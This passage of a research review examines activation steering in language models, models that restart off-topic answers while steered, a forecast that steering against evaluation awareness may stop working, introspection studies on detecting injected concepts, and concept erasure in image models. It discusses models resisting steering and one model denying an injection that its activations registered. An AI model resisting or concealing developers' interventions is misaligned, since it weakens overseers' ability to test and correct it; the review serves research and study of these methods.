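They ran the probes for later layers on the steered activations. The probes detected the added happiness at first, but it was gone within a few layers. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers correct the change, but there are two other possible explanations. Each layer has its own probe, so the added vector might still be present but no longer lie along the direction the later probe measures. Steering at eight layers is also a much bigger intervention than steering at one, so steering at one layer with the same total size might have lasted too. The direction matters as well, because a difference in means worked at a single layer. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that probe weights often steer worse than differences in means.

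Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also steered Llama 3.1 8B at several layers, because they found the effect of steering spread over neighbouring layers. They asked the model whether a transcript showed a behaviour such as deception, and measured how far steering moved its answer:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}}$$

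$D$ is the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No". $D_{\text{on}}$ is the average of $D$ for transcripts with the behaviour. For transcripts without the behaviour, $D_{\text{off}}$ is the average before steering and $D_{\text{steered}}$ is the average during steering. An effect of 1 means that steering closed the whole gap between $D_{\text{off}}$ and $D_{\text{on}}$. For each behaviour, steering was applied at the five adjacent layers with the largest total effect.

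| Behaviour | Layers steered | Best layer for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 11–15 | 12 |
| High stakes | 6–10 | 20 |
| Sycophancy | 6–10 | 19 |

A developer who steers where a probe works best would be about ten layers too late for two of the three behaviours.

Even at the chosen layers, steering mostly changed the model's judgement rather than its behaviour. On unfamiliar conversations, steering for high stakes at a strength of 2 had an effect of 1.34 on the model's answers. The replies it wrote hardly changed, with scores rising from 1.7 to 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Bajwa and Poesio picked the layers for their effect on judgement, so other layers might be better for changing what the model writes. They also scored only 24 replies per setting, using a language model whose scores they hadn't checked against human ratings.

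Steering at more layers doesn't always improve steerability. When Gadgil and colleagues applied CAA vectors at the two most promising layers instead of one, steerability in Llama 2 rose from 1.50 to 1.75, but adding a third layer lowered it to 1.61. With vectors tailored to each input, going from one layer to two cut steerability from 2.36 to 1.19.

### Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

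Researchers who edit facts in language models had met the problem of location earlier. They used causal tracing to find the layers that hold a fact. The experimenter starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". In one example, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability recovers:

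$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, layers restored}) - p(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues used the average results to decide which layer's weights to change in ROME, their method for making a model state a different fact.

If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

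These figures may understate how well tracing predicts success. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results at the last layer. But the high success rates also support the paper's conclusion, because ROME could overwrite facts at layers where tracing found little sign of them. In a version of the task designed to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing effect did predict success, but far less well than the choice of layer did.

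Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later found something similar for steering. They used Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a method that makes answers more truthful by steering the 16 heads where probes best separate true from false answers. With differences in means as steering vectors, steering these heads worked much better than steering random sets of 16, which seemed to suggest that truthfulness was located there.

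Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets now did about as well as the selected one, and both came close to the result of training with no restriction on which heads to edit. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The selected heads had apparently done better at first because the simple recipe produced better vectors there. A failure at one location can therefore come from a poor vector. The experiment doesn't show that a fixed vector can work at any location, though, because the strength of the trained edits varies with the activation, which makes them more flexible than ordinary steering vectors.

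### Changing the layer or changing the vector

Gadgil and colleagues tested both remedies, so their effects can be roughly compared. One method keeps the layer fixed but replaces the CAA vector with a separate vector for each input, produced by a small trained network. The other keeps the CAA vector but predicts the layer. In Llama 2, the new vectors raised steerability from 1.26 to 2.10, while predicting the layer raised it to only 1.50. The new vectors also helped more in Qwen 1.5, reaching 1.89 against 1.68. In Qwen 3, predicting the layer helped slightly more, reaching 0.99 against 0.87.

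A wrong layer therefore explains only some of the failures. It was a major cause in Qwen 3, where the fixed layer worked for barely half of the inputs. It can't explain the function and task vectors that fell short at every layer. It probably doesn't explain the worst persona datasets either, since Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again and mostly chose the same one. Even with a tailored vector and a predicted layer, 8% of inputs in the two older models and about 20% in Qwen 3 were not steerable.

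## A model that returns to its topic while being steered

Even when the effect of steering doesn't fade within the layers, a model can undo it in the words it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards a sparse autoencoder feature for body positions. The model started by writing about standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

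McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. It is an exception to the seventh assumption, that later computation leaves the change in place. It is rare, and most of the evidence suggests that the model reacts to its own off-topic text rather than to the steering.

### How often it happens

The experiment used 38 requests for explanations, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. The five models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. For each request, McKenzie and colleagues drew features at random, excluding those with abstract labels and those normally active in an answer to that request.

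They set the strength separately for each feature, so that the model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100. Unsteered answers scored about 90. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, counted a new attempt only where the model explicitly started again, and it scored each attempt for answering the question and avoiding the feature's topic. The resistance rate is then

$$\text{resistance} = P(\text{restart}) \times P(\text{last attempt beats first} \mid \text{restart})$$

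Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and about half of those restarts improved the score, for a resistance rate of 3.8%. The other four models stayed below 1%. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering causes the restarts. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B highest.

The rate of successful restarts depends heavily on steering strength. When McKenzie and colleagues stopped tuning the strength to each feature, the rate peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the usual one. Restarts don't seem to depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%, although that is only about ten of 278 answers.

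Only one of the five models stands out, so we can't tell whether size, architecture or training makes the difference. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the models at different depths, about 41% of the way through the layers of Llama 3.3 70B but 59% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They picked the earlier layer after seeing that it gave clearer examples of resistance, and they suspect that steering there leaves more layers in which to correct the change. Depth probably isn't the whole explanation, because they steered the largest Gemma at 48%, also chosen for showing more resistance, and it still rarely recovered.

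### What triggers a restart

A model might restart its answer because it detects something wrong in its activations or because it reads what it has just written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model, without steering, the off-topic openings of steered answers as if it had written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted on the same questions only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

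Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. Steering, if anything, gets in the way.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, with the vector still pushing it away. Perhaps the first few relevant sentences make further relevant sentences more likely, as they would in any text. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 successful recoveries, using a separate relevance score:

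| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| With no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The inserted passages, which were as long as the model's recovered text, account for about 22 of the 46 points gained. McKenzie and colleagues treat the rest as the main thing to explain. The model's own correction may be more useful context than a generic passage, or restarting may engage some internal mechanism that suppresses the steering.

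Selection may also explain some of the difference. An answer counted as a successful recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, so the bottom row leaves out restarts that didn't help. The middle row's continuations weren't filtered this way, and their average includes the failures. Including the unhelpful restarts would probably lower the 54.5 and shrink the half of the difference that is still unexplained.

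### Making restarts rarer or more common

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They found 26 candidates by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers shuffled onto the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Doing the same to random features that were equally active raised it slightly, to 7.9%.

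This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, but they don't look like a dedicated detector of off-topic text. Many were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones, and some of their labels refer to formatting or hesitation. Three-quarters of the restarts also remained after the features were removed. On 20 new questions, removing the features again made restarts rarer, but with about 240 answers per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

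A prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful ones from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded with or without the prompt. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it also restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Getting a model to write "wait, that's not right" seems to be much easier than getting it to recover.

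### Which kinds of steering a model might undo

"Later computation" can mean the remaining layers for the current token or all later tokens. The restarts are evidence about the later tokens, but they don't show that later layers remove the vector. The reference to Snell's law suggests that some of the vector's influence remained.

More than 96% of Llama's steered answers contained no successful restart, but in some of these the model may have drifted back to the question without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure this silent recovery with a second judge. They stopped relying on that judge for quantitative claims when a human rater gave an average of 3.3 out of 10 to answers it had rated 8 or higher.

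McKenzie and colleagues left out abstract features because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal, but developers mostly want to steer abstract things, such as honesty or caution. A vector for caution may leave the answer on topic and give the model nothing obvious to correct. If models did resist such vectors, the resistance could block malicious interventions as easily as helpful ones, but the study didn't test safety-related steering.

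### A forecast that steering will stop working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, treats the recovery in Llama as an early warning. It argues that steering works only within a range of strengths, because the model recovers from weaker steering and becomes incoherent under stronger steering. If better models can recover from stronger steering but still become incoherent at the same strength as before, the range will shrink until no strength works. Developers could then no longer rely on steering to counter evaluation awareness in their safety tests.

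The post supports this with a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence, and the models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The smaller models could be pushed into answering "owl" while still solving simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave that answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, the range of steering strengths that changed the answer without making the model incoherent also narrowed as size increased.

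This evidence is weak. The vectors came from single pairs of words, whereas Braun needed about 150 pairs for a stable persona vector, and the coding test had only five questions. Making a model state a specific falsehood may also be unusually hard. The post's author suggests in the comments that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make the facts harder to override even if the models could not recover from steering. Other kinds of steering do work in the larger Gemma models. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3* describes changing the behaviour of the 27-billion-parameter version with sparse autoencoder features.

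Broader comparisons of model sizes disagree with one another. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that CAA had less effect in larger models and fitted the curve

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the largest effect at any layer and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. But Meta released Llama 2 in only those three sizes, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points that fall and level off. Even taken at face value, the curve flattens out above zero, so it doesn't predict that steering will stop working.

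In Billa's tests on the Pythia family, by contrast, the average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with little gain after 2.8 billion.

Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers measure strength. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, point out that the same nominal strength is a different-sized push in each model. In the Qwen 3 models they tested, the raw vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the activation, with no regular relation to model size. They therefore made the push a fixed fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

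$$h' = h + c\,\|h\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

where $d$ is the steering direction. They also chose the layer and strength for each model on one set of concepts and tested them on another. From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so there may be no trend at all. Steering also had a clear effect in all five models they tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters.

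That is the best evidence against the forecast so far, but it doesn't address recovery. Wu, Zhao and Chen measured how steering changed the probability of words such as "Paris" after neutral prompts. A model that wrote about Paris for two sentences and then returned to the question would have passed their test.

### Whether models detect injected concepts

The forecast also relies on evidence that models can sometimes detect steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to Claude models' activations and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. The best model both detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, according to a 商傳媒 news report, *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026). Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, generally did best, but Lindsey found that the trend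 across models was complicated and depended on their later training.

In a follow-up that 商傳媒 also describes, Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported the injection in up to 53.9% of cases and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, and neither reported one when there was none. Naming the concept seems to be separate from detecting the injection, because an injected concept tends to appear in whatever the model writes, including its guess. This may be why *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found nothing when it required the model to do both together. The concept's appearance in the model's writing also suggests that a model can report steering and still be affected by it.

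A correct "yes" may not mean that the model has examined its own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from tampering with their input, and concluded that the models detect anomalies in general. *Introspection or entropy?* raises the possibility that injection merely distorts the output, and tests whether injection also makes models answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions.

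A model's denial can also be misleading. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept, although the logit lens revealed a detection signal that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

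In December, Shiller reran a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy" (*LLM Introspection*, 2026). Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models. The models most likely to be able to introspect belong to companies such as Anthropic, and outsiders can't run the experiments on them.

Shiller's review weakens the case that models will resist steering because they detect it internally. It affects the rest of the forecast less, because Llama's restarts don't require introspection. A model only has to recognise from its own text that it has left the topic, and stronger models will probably be better at that. Steering that leaves no obvious trace in the text should be less prone to this kind of correction. One of Anthropic's vectors against evaluation awareness still changed the behaviour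 of Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than Llama 3.3 70B. A better test of the forecast would steer models of several sizes, with comparable strength, towards honesty or away from evaluation awareness, and have people judge whether the effect lasts to the end of a long answer.

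## Erasing "horse" from an image model damages "donkey"

The goal of erasing "horse" from an image model is to stop it drawing horses without affecting anything else it draws. But the model may still draw a horse when asked for a jockey at a racetrack (leakage), or it may become unable to draw a donkey (neighbour damage). Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that both failures come from entanglement. On their account, the model represents horses and donkeys in overlapping ways, so no method can completely remove one without harming the other.

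Their tests of thirteen erasure methods are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but their proof that it is unavoidable has serious gaps. Some of the damage they count is also arguably what a complete erasure should cause.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues erased dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older open model. They gave each edited model four kinds of prompt. Direct prompts named the erased concept. Indirect prompts didn't name it but used words that often appear with it in image captions, such as "saddle" and "polo" for horse. Neighbour prompts named related concepts, and control prompts named unrelated ones, such as a cactus. A classifier gave every picture one of 65 labels.

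Neighbour preservation is the edited model's accuracy on neighbour prompts as a percentage of the unedited model's. If the unedited model drew a recognisable donkey 80% of the time and the edited model did so 20% of the time, preservation for donkeys would be 25%. The table shows averages over the five targets for eight of the methods and for the unedited model.

| Method | Target absent, direct prompts (%) | Target present, indirect prompts (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
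|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SAeUron (no castle) | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 |

None of the thirteen methods removed the target from more than 90% of direct prompts while preserving more than 80% of neighbours.

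*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes an erasure method designed to withstand people who search for prompts that bring the erased concept back. In the first stage, the experimenter erases the concept, finds an artificial word that still makes the edited model draw it, erases that too, and repeats. This repeated erasure ruins the model, so the second stage starts again from the original and erases the concept once, pushing the model away from all the artificial words and towards "anchor" concepts that should survive. Srivatsan and colleagues report that the method largely preserves the model's usefulness, but they define usefulness as an average over all other concepts, which would hardly change if the model lost a few concepts close to the erased one.

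SEOT edits the encoded prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. When the prompt doesn't mention a horse, there is presumably little for it to remove. After SEOT erased "horse", the model kept 97% of its accuracy on neighbouring concepts but still drew horses for 38.5% of indirect prompts, about half the original rate.

Strong erasure doesn't have to do as much damage as STEREO did. SLD, which pushes away from the target during denoising, leaked less than STEREO and preserved three times as much. RECE, which calculates new cross-attention weights, did about as well as SLD. UCE, a related method, leaked less than SEOT and preserved slightly more. The amount of damage therefore depends heavily on the method, even if no method avoids the trade-off entirely.

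### Removing a few sparse features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, erase concepts with a sparse autoencoder trained on the image model's cross-attention activations. They give each feature $i$ a score for the concept $c$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{not } c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{not } c)}$$

Here $\mu_i(c)$ is the feature's average activity in pictures of the concept and $\mu_i(\text{not } c)$ is its average in other pictures. A feature that accounts for 10% of all activity in horse pictures and 1% elsewhere scores 0.09. While the model generates an image, the method multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number and leaves the rest unchanged. About two features per object were enough to recognise most objects.

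This should favour the neighbours, since most of what horses and donkeys share stays in place. It should also allow leakage, because words like "jockey" can still activate the parts of the horse representation that remain. *SAEmnesia* (2025) adds that the autoencoder's training can spread one concept over several features, so that removing a few would leave some of it behind. (*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tries to solve this by training the autoencoder to give different concepts different patterns of features.)

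The results for horse and cat fit this explanation. SAeUron preserved 82% of horse's neighbours and 86% of cat's, but horses still appeared in 39.5% of pictures from indirect prompts, and cats in 37.5%. Dog doesn't fit, since SAeUron preserved only 4% of its neighbours. Wang and colleagues attribute SAeUron's better preservation to small changes in activations. But they also report that it moved activations about ten times as far as methods that retrain the model, so changing few features evidently doesn't guarantee a small change in activations.

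Their test may also be unfair to SAeUron. They set one feature per target to zero, whereas Cywiński and Deja tuned the number of features and the negative multiplier for each object. In Cywiński and Deja's own tests, SAeUron removed the target object from 84% of pictures and kept 90% accuracy on other objects. However, the 90% figure covers all the other objects in the benchmark, not just those most similar to the target.

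### The entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues represent a concept $c$ as a region $R_c$ in activation space, containing the activations of all prompts that make the model draw it. They enlarge each region by a margin $\rho$, written $R_c^{(\rho)}$, and define the entanglement of a target $u$ as the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

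If κ is 0, the target shares nothing with other concepts. If it is 1, they cover its whole region.

Nobody can calculate such volumes directly in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. They run the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only its name, and record the cross-attention output in the middle of the network at step 25 of 50, averaged over the image. From ten plausible candidates, they keep as neighbours those whose average activation is close to the target's. The margin is the median distance between pairs of the target's own activations. The estimate of κ is the share of target activations within this margin of any neighbour's activation.

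Suppose activations were single numbers, with four horse activations at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The six distances between them have a median of 1.5. If the donkey activations are at 4.5 and 6, the horse activations at 3 and 4 are within 1.5 of one, and the estimate is 0.5. (The real estimate uses one minus the cosine as its distance.)

The table gives the estimates, with the percentage of neighbours preserved by three methods. Erased Stable Diffusion is ESD for short.

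| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral | 32.0 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah | 27.6 | 72.4 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule | 14.7 | 71.4 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub | 13.8 | 67.4 | 58.0 |
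| Dog | 0.89 | puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever | 1.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

For STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both train against prompts that bring the target back, preservation of neighbouring concepts falls steadily as κ rises. ESD shows almost no relationship between the two, and the neighbours of its most entangled target survived best. Wang and colleagues expect the relationship to be clearest for methods that erase strongly, so ESD's results don't refute their prediction, but it then applies to fewer methods.

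### When the neighbour is a horse

All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs. A model with "dog" erased shouldn't draw labradors, so STEREO's 1.8% could mean the erasure worked. The same applies to mares, stallions, foals and ponies when the target is "horse". Mares alone account for 0.78 of the 0.81 horse estimate, while donkeys alone would give 0.41.

This offers another explanation for the pattern in the table. None of castle's neighbours is clearly a type of castle, one of cat's five is a domestic cat, four of horse's seven are horses, four of bear's five are bears, and all of dog's are dogs. Ranking the targets by this share gives the same order as ranking them by κ. Preservation may therefore fall because a larger share of the neighbours are examples of the concept being erased.

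Some of STEREO's damage is still real. It left an average of 27.6% across five neighbours, so even if it wiped out kittens completely, lynxes, leopards, tigers and cheetahs kept at most 34.5% on average. The same calculation gives an average of at most 34.3% for donkeys, zebras and mules.

Wang and colleagues later added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, using four methods. Average preservation fell from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83). The decline is small, and nearly all the neighbours are again subtypes, such as cobras, salmon and oaks. Subtypes dominate at both ends of the range, so they can't easily explain the decline, but they make it hard to call the losses damage.

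Some of the added figures are also hard to reconcile. After SalUn, which retrains selected weights, erased "butterfly", the model drew the requested thing for only 0.9% of neighbour and control prompts combined, down from 36.0%. Yet the same table reports that 73.1% of the neighbours and 93.9% of the controls survived. The broad ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages, because STEREO has the worst average and UCE the best on both measures of damage.

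Only three combinations of method and target met both thresholds, 90% for direct erasure and 80% for neighbours. These were SEOT on castle, AdvUnlearn on castle, and ESD on snake. Castle and snake were the two least entangled targets. AdvUnlearn's result is the only convincing one, with no castles on direct prompts and 1% on indirect ones. SEOT reduced castles on indirect prompts only from 9.5% to 6.5%, and after ESD erased "snake", the model could still generate most of its cobras and pythons.

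### A lower limit on the damage

The theorem puts a lower limit on the damage that any strong erasure must cause:

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

$\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the average distance the edit moves the activations for other concepts, so a small $\gamma$ means the edit preserves those concepts well. $L$ limits how sharply the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activation moves. If $L$ is 0.2, moving an activation by 1 changes the probability by at most 0.2.

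The proof has three steps:

1. Take a prompt that always produced a horse. After the edit, it may do so with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, so the probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$. Its activation must therefore have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the horse region. Assume that at least the same fraction of prompts for other concepts have activations in the shared part. The edit moves those activations by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$ too.
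3. Even if the edit moves nothing else, the average movement for other concepts is at least κ times that distance.

With an illustrative $L$ of 0.2 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, horse activations must move by at least 0.95/0.2 = 4.75. The limit on $\gamma$ for horse is then 0.81 × 4.75, or about 3.8, and the limit for castle is about 1.3. Tolerating horses in half of all pictures would lower the limit for horse to about 2.0. Perfect erasure with no movement elsewhere would be possible only if κ were zero.

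### Where the proof breaks down

The argument depends on donkey and horse activations overlapping, which conflicts with the smoothness assumption behind $L$. If a donkey prompt and a horse prompt have the same activation, smoothness implies that they produce horses with equal probability. The donkey prompt then also always produces a picture with a horse in it, and the edit is meant to remove such pictures. With an $L$ of 0.2, a prompt that never produces a horse must be at least 5 units from every activation in the horse region.

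Wang and colleagues count regions within the margin of each other as overlapping, which lets them include such prompts. But the first step of the proof applies only to prompts that produce horses. They extend it to nearby activations by arguing that movement changes continuously. Movement can change continuously and still shrink to zero between a horse and a donkey, so the proof doesn't rule out an edit that removes one and leaves the other alone.

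The second step also substitutes one fraction for another. κ is the fraction of the horse region that other concepts share, but $\gamma$ is an average over the prompts for those concepts, so it depends on the fraction of their prompts that fall in the shared part. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 10 and other concepts share 8 of it, so κ is 0.8. If those concepts fill a volume of 1,000 and their prompts spread evenly over it, only 0.8% of the prompts fall in the shared part. The guaranteed average movement is then a hundredth of what the formula gives. Wang and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, but they justify it with the even spread of prompts, which doesn't generally support it.

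They tested smoothness by changing the prompts given to the unedited model, and no pair of prompts implied an $L$ above 0.174. But the proof compares an unedited model with an edited one. An edit could alter how later layers use an activation without changing the activation much, and varying the prompts wouldn't reveal this.

The other assumption is that erasure has to move the target's activations by some minimum distance. In a test of six methods for erasing "horse", all six moved horse activations, by roughly 6 to 16 units on average. They also moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer further than those for castles and cars. For TRUST, a method that retrains only neurons linked to the target, the averages were 15.8 for horse, 8.8 for the related animals and 3.1 for the unrelated concepts. This is good evidence that edits also affect related concepts, though six examples can't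 show that every possible edit must.

Even a reliable limit on how far erasure moves other concepts' activations wouldn't limit the damage to those concepts. When ESD erased "dog", it moved the activations of neighbouring concepts further than it did for any other target, yet the model still drew those neighbours at 93.5% of its original accuracy. When STEREO erased "horse", it moved the activations for castles and cars less than any other method did, but the model kept only 27% of its accuracy on the unrelated controls.

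### One layer and one denoising step

The estimate of κ depends on the step and layer at which it is measured. For castle, it was 0.77 at step 10, 0.27 at step 25 and 0.20 at step 40. Across six layers at step 25, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 for castle and from 0.36 to 0.78 for cat. The order of the targets was more stable, with rank correlations of at least 0.80 between the usual layer and the others. But a correlation of 0.80 is easy to reach with only five targets, one of which usually has a value far from the rest.

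In the most direct test of the formula, Wang and colleagues found that STEREO moved the neighbours' activations further when the target was more entangled, from 75.9 for castle to 257.0 for dog, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They also solved the formula for $L$ at each target and got nearly the same value every time, between 0.0032 and 0.0035. They interpret this as a sign that STEREO does almost exactly the minimum damage the theorem allows.

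However, they measured κ in the middle of the network and the movement at a later layer. With their own estimates of κ for that later layer, the rank correlation falls to 0.60, and $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050. The near-constant value therefore seems to depend on combining measurements from two layers. It is also hard to reconcile with the comparison of methods, where SLD and RECE erased as thoroughly as STEREO and preserved far more.

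### Newer image models

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the work on SDXL and FLUX, using only ESD on three targets. SDXL is a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4. FLUX processes text and image together and has no separate cross-attention layers.

On SDXL, neighbour preservation fell as κ rose, as predicted, from 90.9% for cat (κ = 0.65) to 85.0% for castle (0.72) and 77.1% for dog (0.92). Castle was more entangled than cat this time, so the result doesn't simply repeat the contrast between buildings and animals. But with only three targets, the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six.

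On FLUX, ESD preserved 36% to 41% of neighbours but at least 95% of controls, so the damage was severe and mostly limited to neighbours. Wang and colleagues couldn't test whether the damage depends on κ, because their substitute estimate of κ was close to 1 even for an aeroplane and a teapot. They also found no overlap between the targets and their neighbours in FLUX's text encoder, so entanglement can arise, or at least cause damage, after the model has encoded the prompt.

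### Evidence from EraseBench

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) had already reported neighbour damage, using a benchmark of more than 100 concepts called EraseBench. The benchmark's test of similar-looking objects avoids much of the subtype problem. When the target is "cat", the test counts "kitten" and "tabby" as other names for the target and measures damage on tigers and cheetahs. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the requested object, averaged over ten targets.

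| Method | Erased target (%) | Similar objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 |

Similar objects lost about 20 points under four of the five methods, clear evidence that the damage extends beyond subtypes. The damage also looks less like a smooth trade-off than Wang and colleagues' theory suggests, because Receler left a third as many targets as ESD with practically the same damage.

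Erasing an artist's style did more damage. Accuracy for similar artists fell from 69.0% to 22.8% with Receler and to 27.4% with AdvUnlearn. Erasure also caused damage between concepts that are related but don't look alike, such as the sun and the moon. In a study with 11 participants, people generally preferred the unedited model's pictures of unerased concepts, even over those from UCE, which preserved accuracy best.

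The most informative experiment varies the retain set, the list of concepts a method tries to keep. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the retain set one by one. Images of the relatives improved, but cats gradually came back. This is stronger evidence for the trade-off than a comparison of methods, because the target stays the same while the protection changes. They show the effect in example pictures but don't give a rate, so its size is unknown.

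### Protecting the neighbours

Wang and colleagues tested several methods meant to limit damage to other concepts. TRUST removed the target from 94.2% of direct prompts and preserved 76.4% of neighbours. CPE, which trains small add-on components while holding other concepts steady, reached 99.6% and 71.9%. Both are far better than STEREO, but only slightly better than AdvUnlearn, which scored 98.5% and 71.5%. SAFREE, which filters the encoded prompt, was worse than AdvUnlearn on both measures. UCE preserved the most neighbours. It can take a list of concepts to protect, but Wang and colleagues left that list empty. Listing the neighbours might help UCE preserve even more of them, or it might let the target return, as happened in EraseBench.

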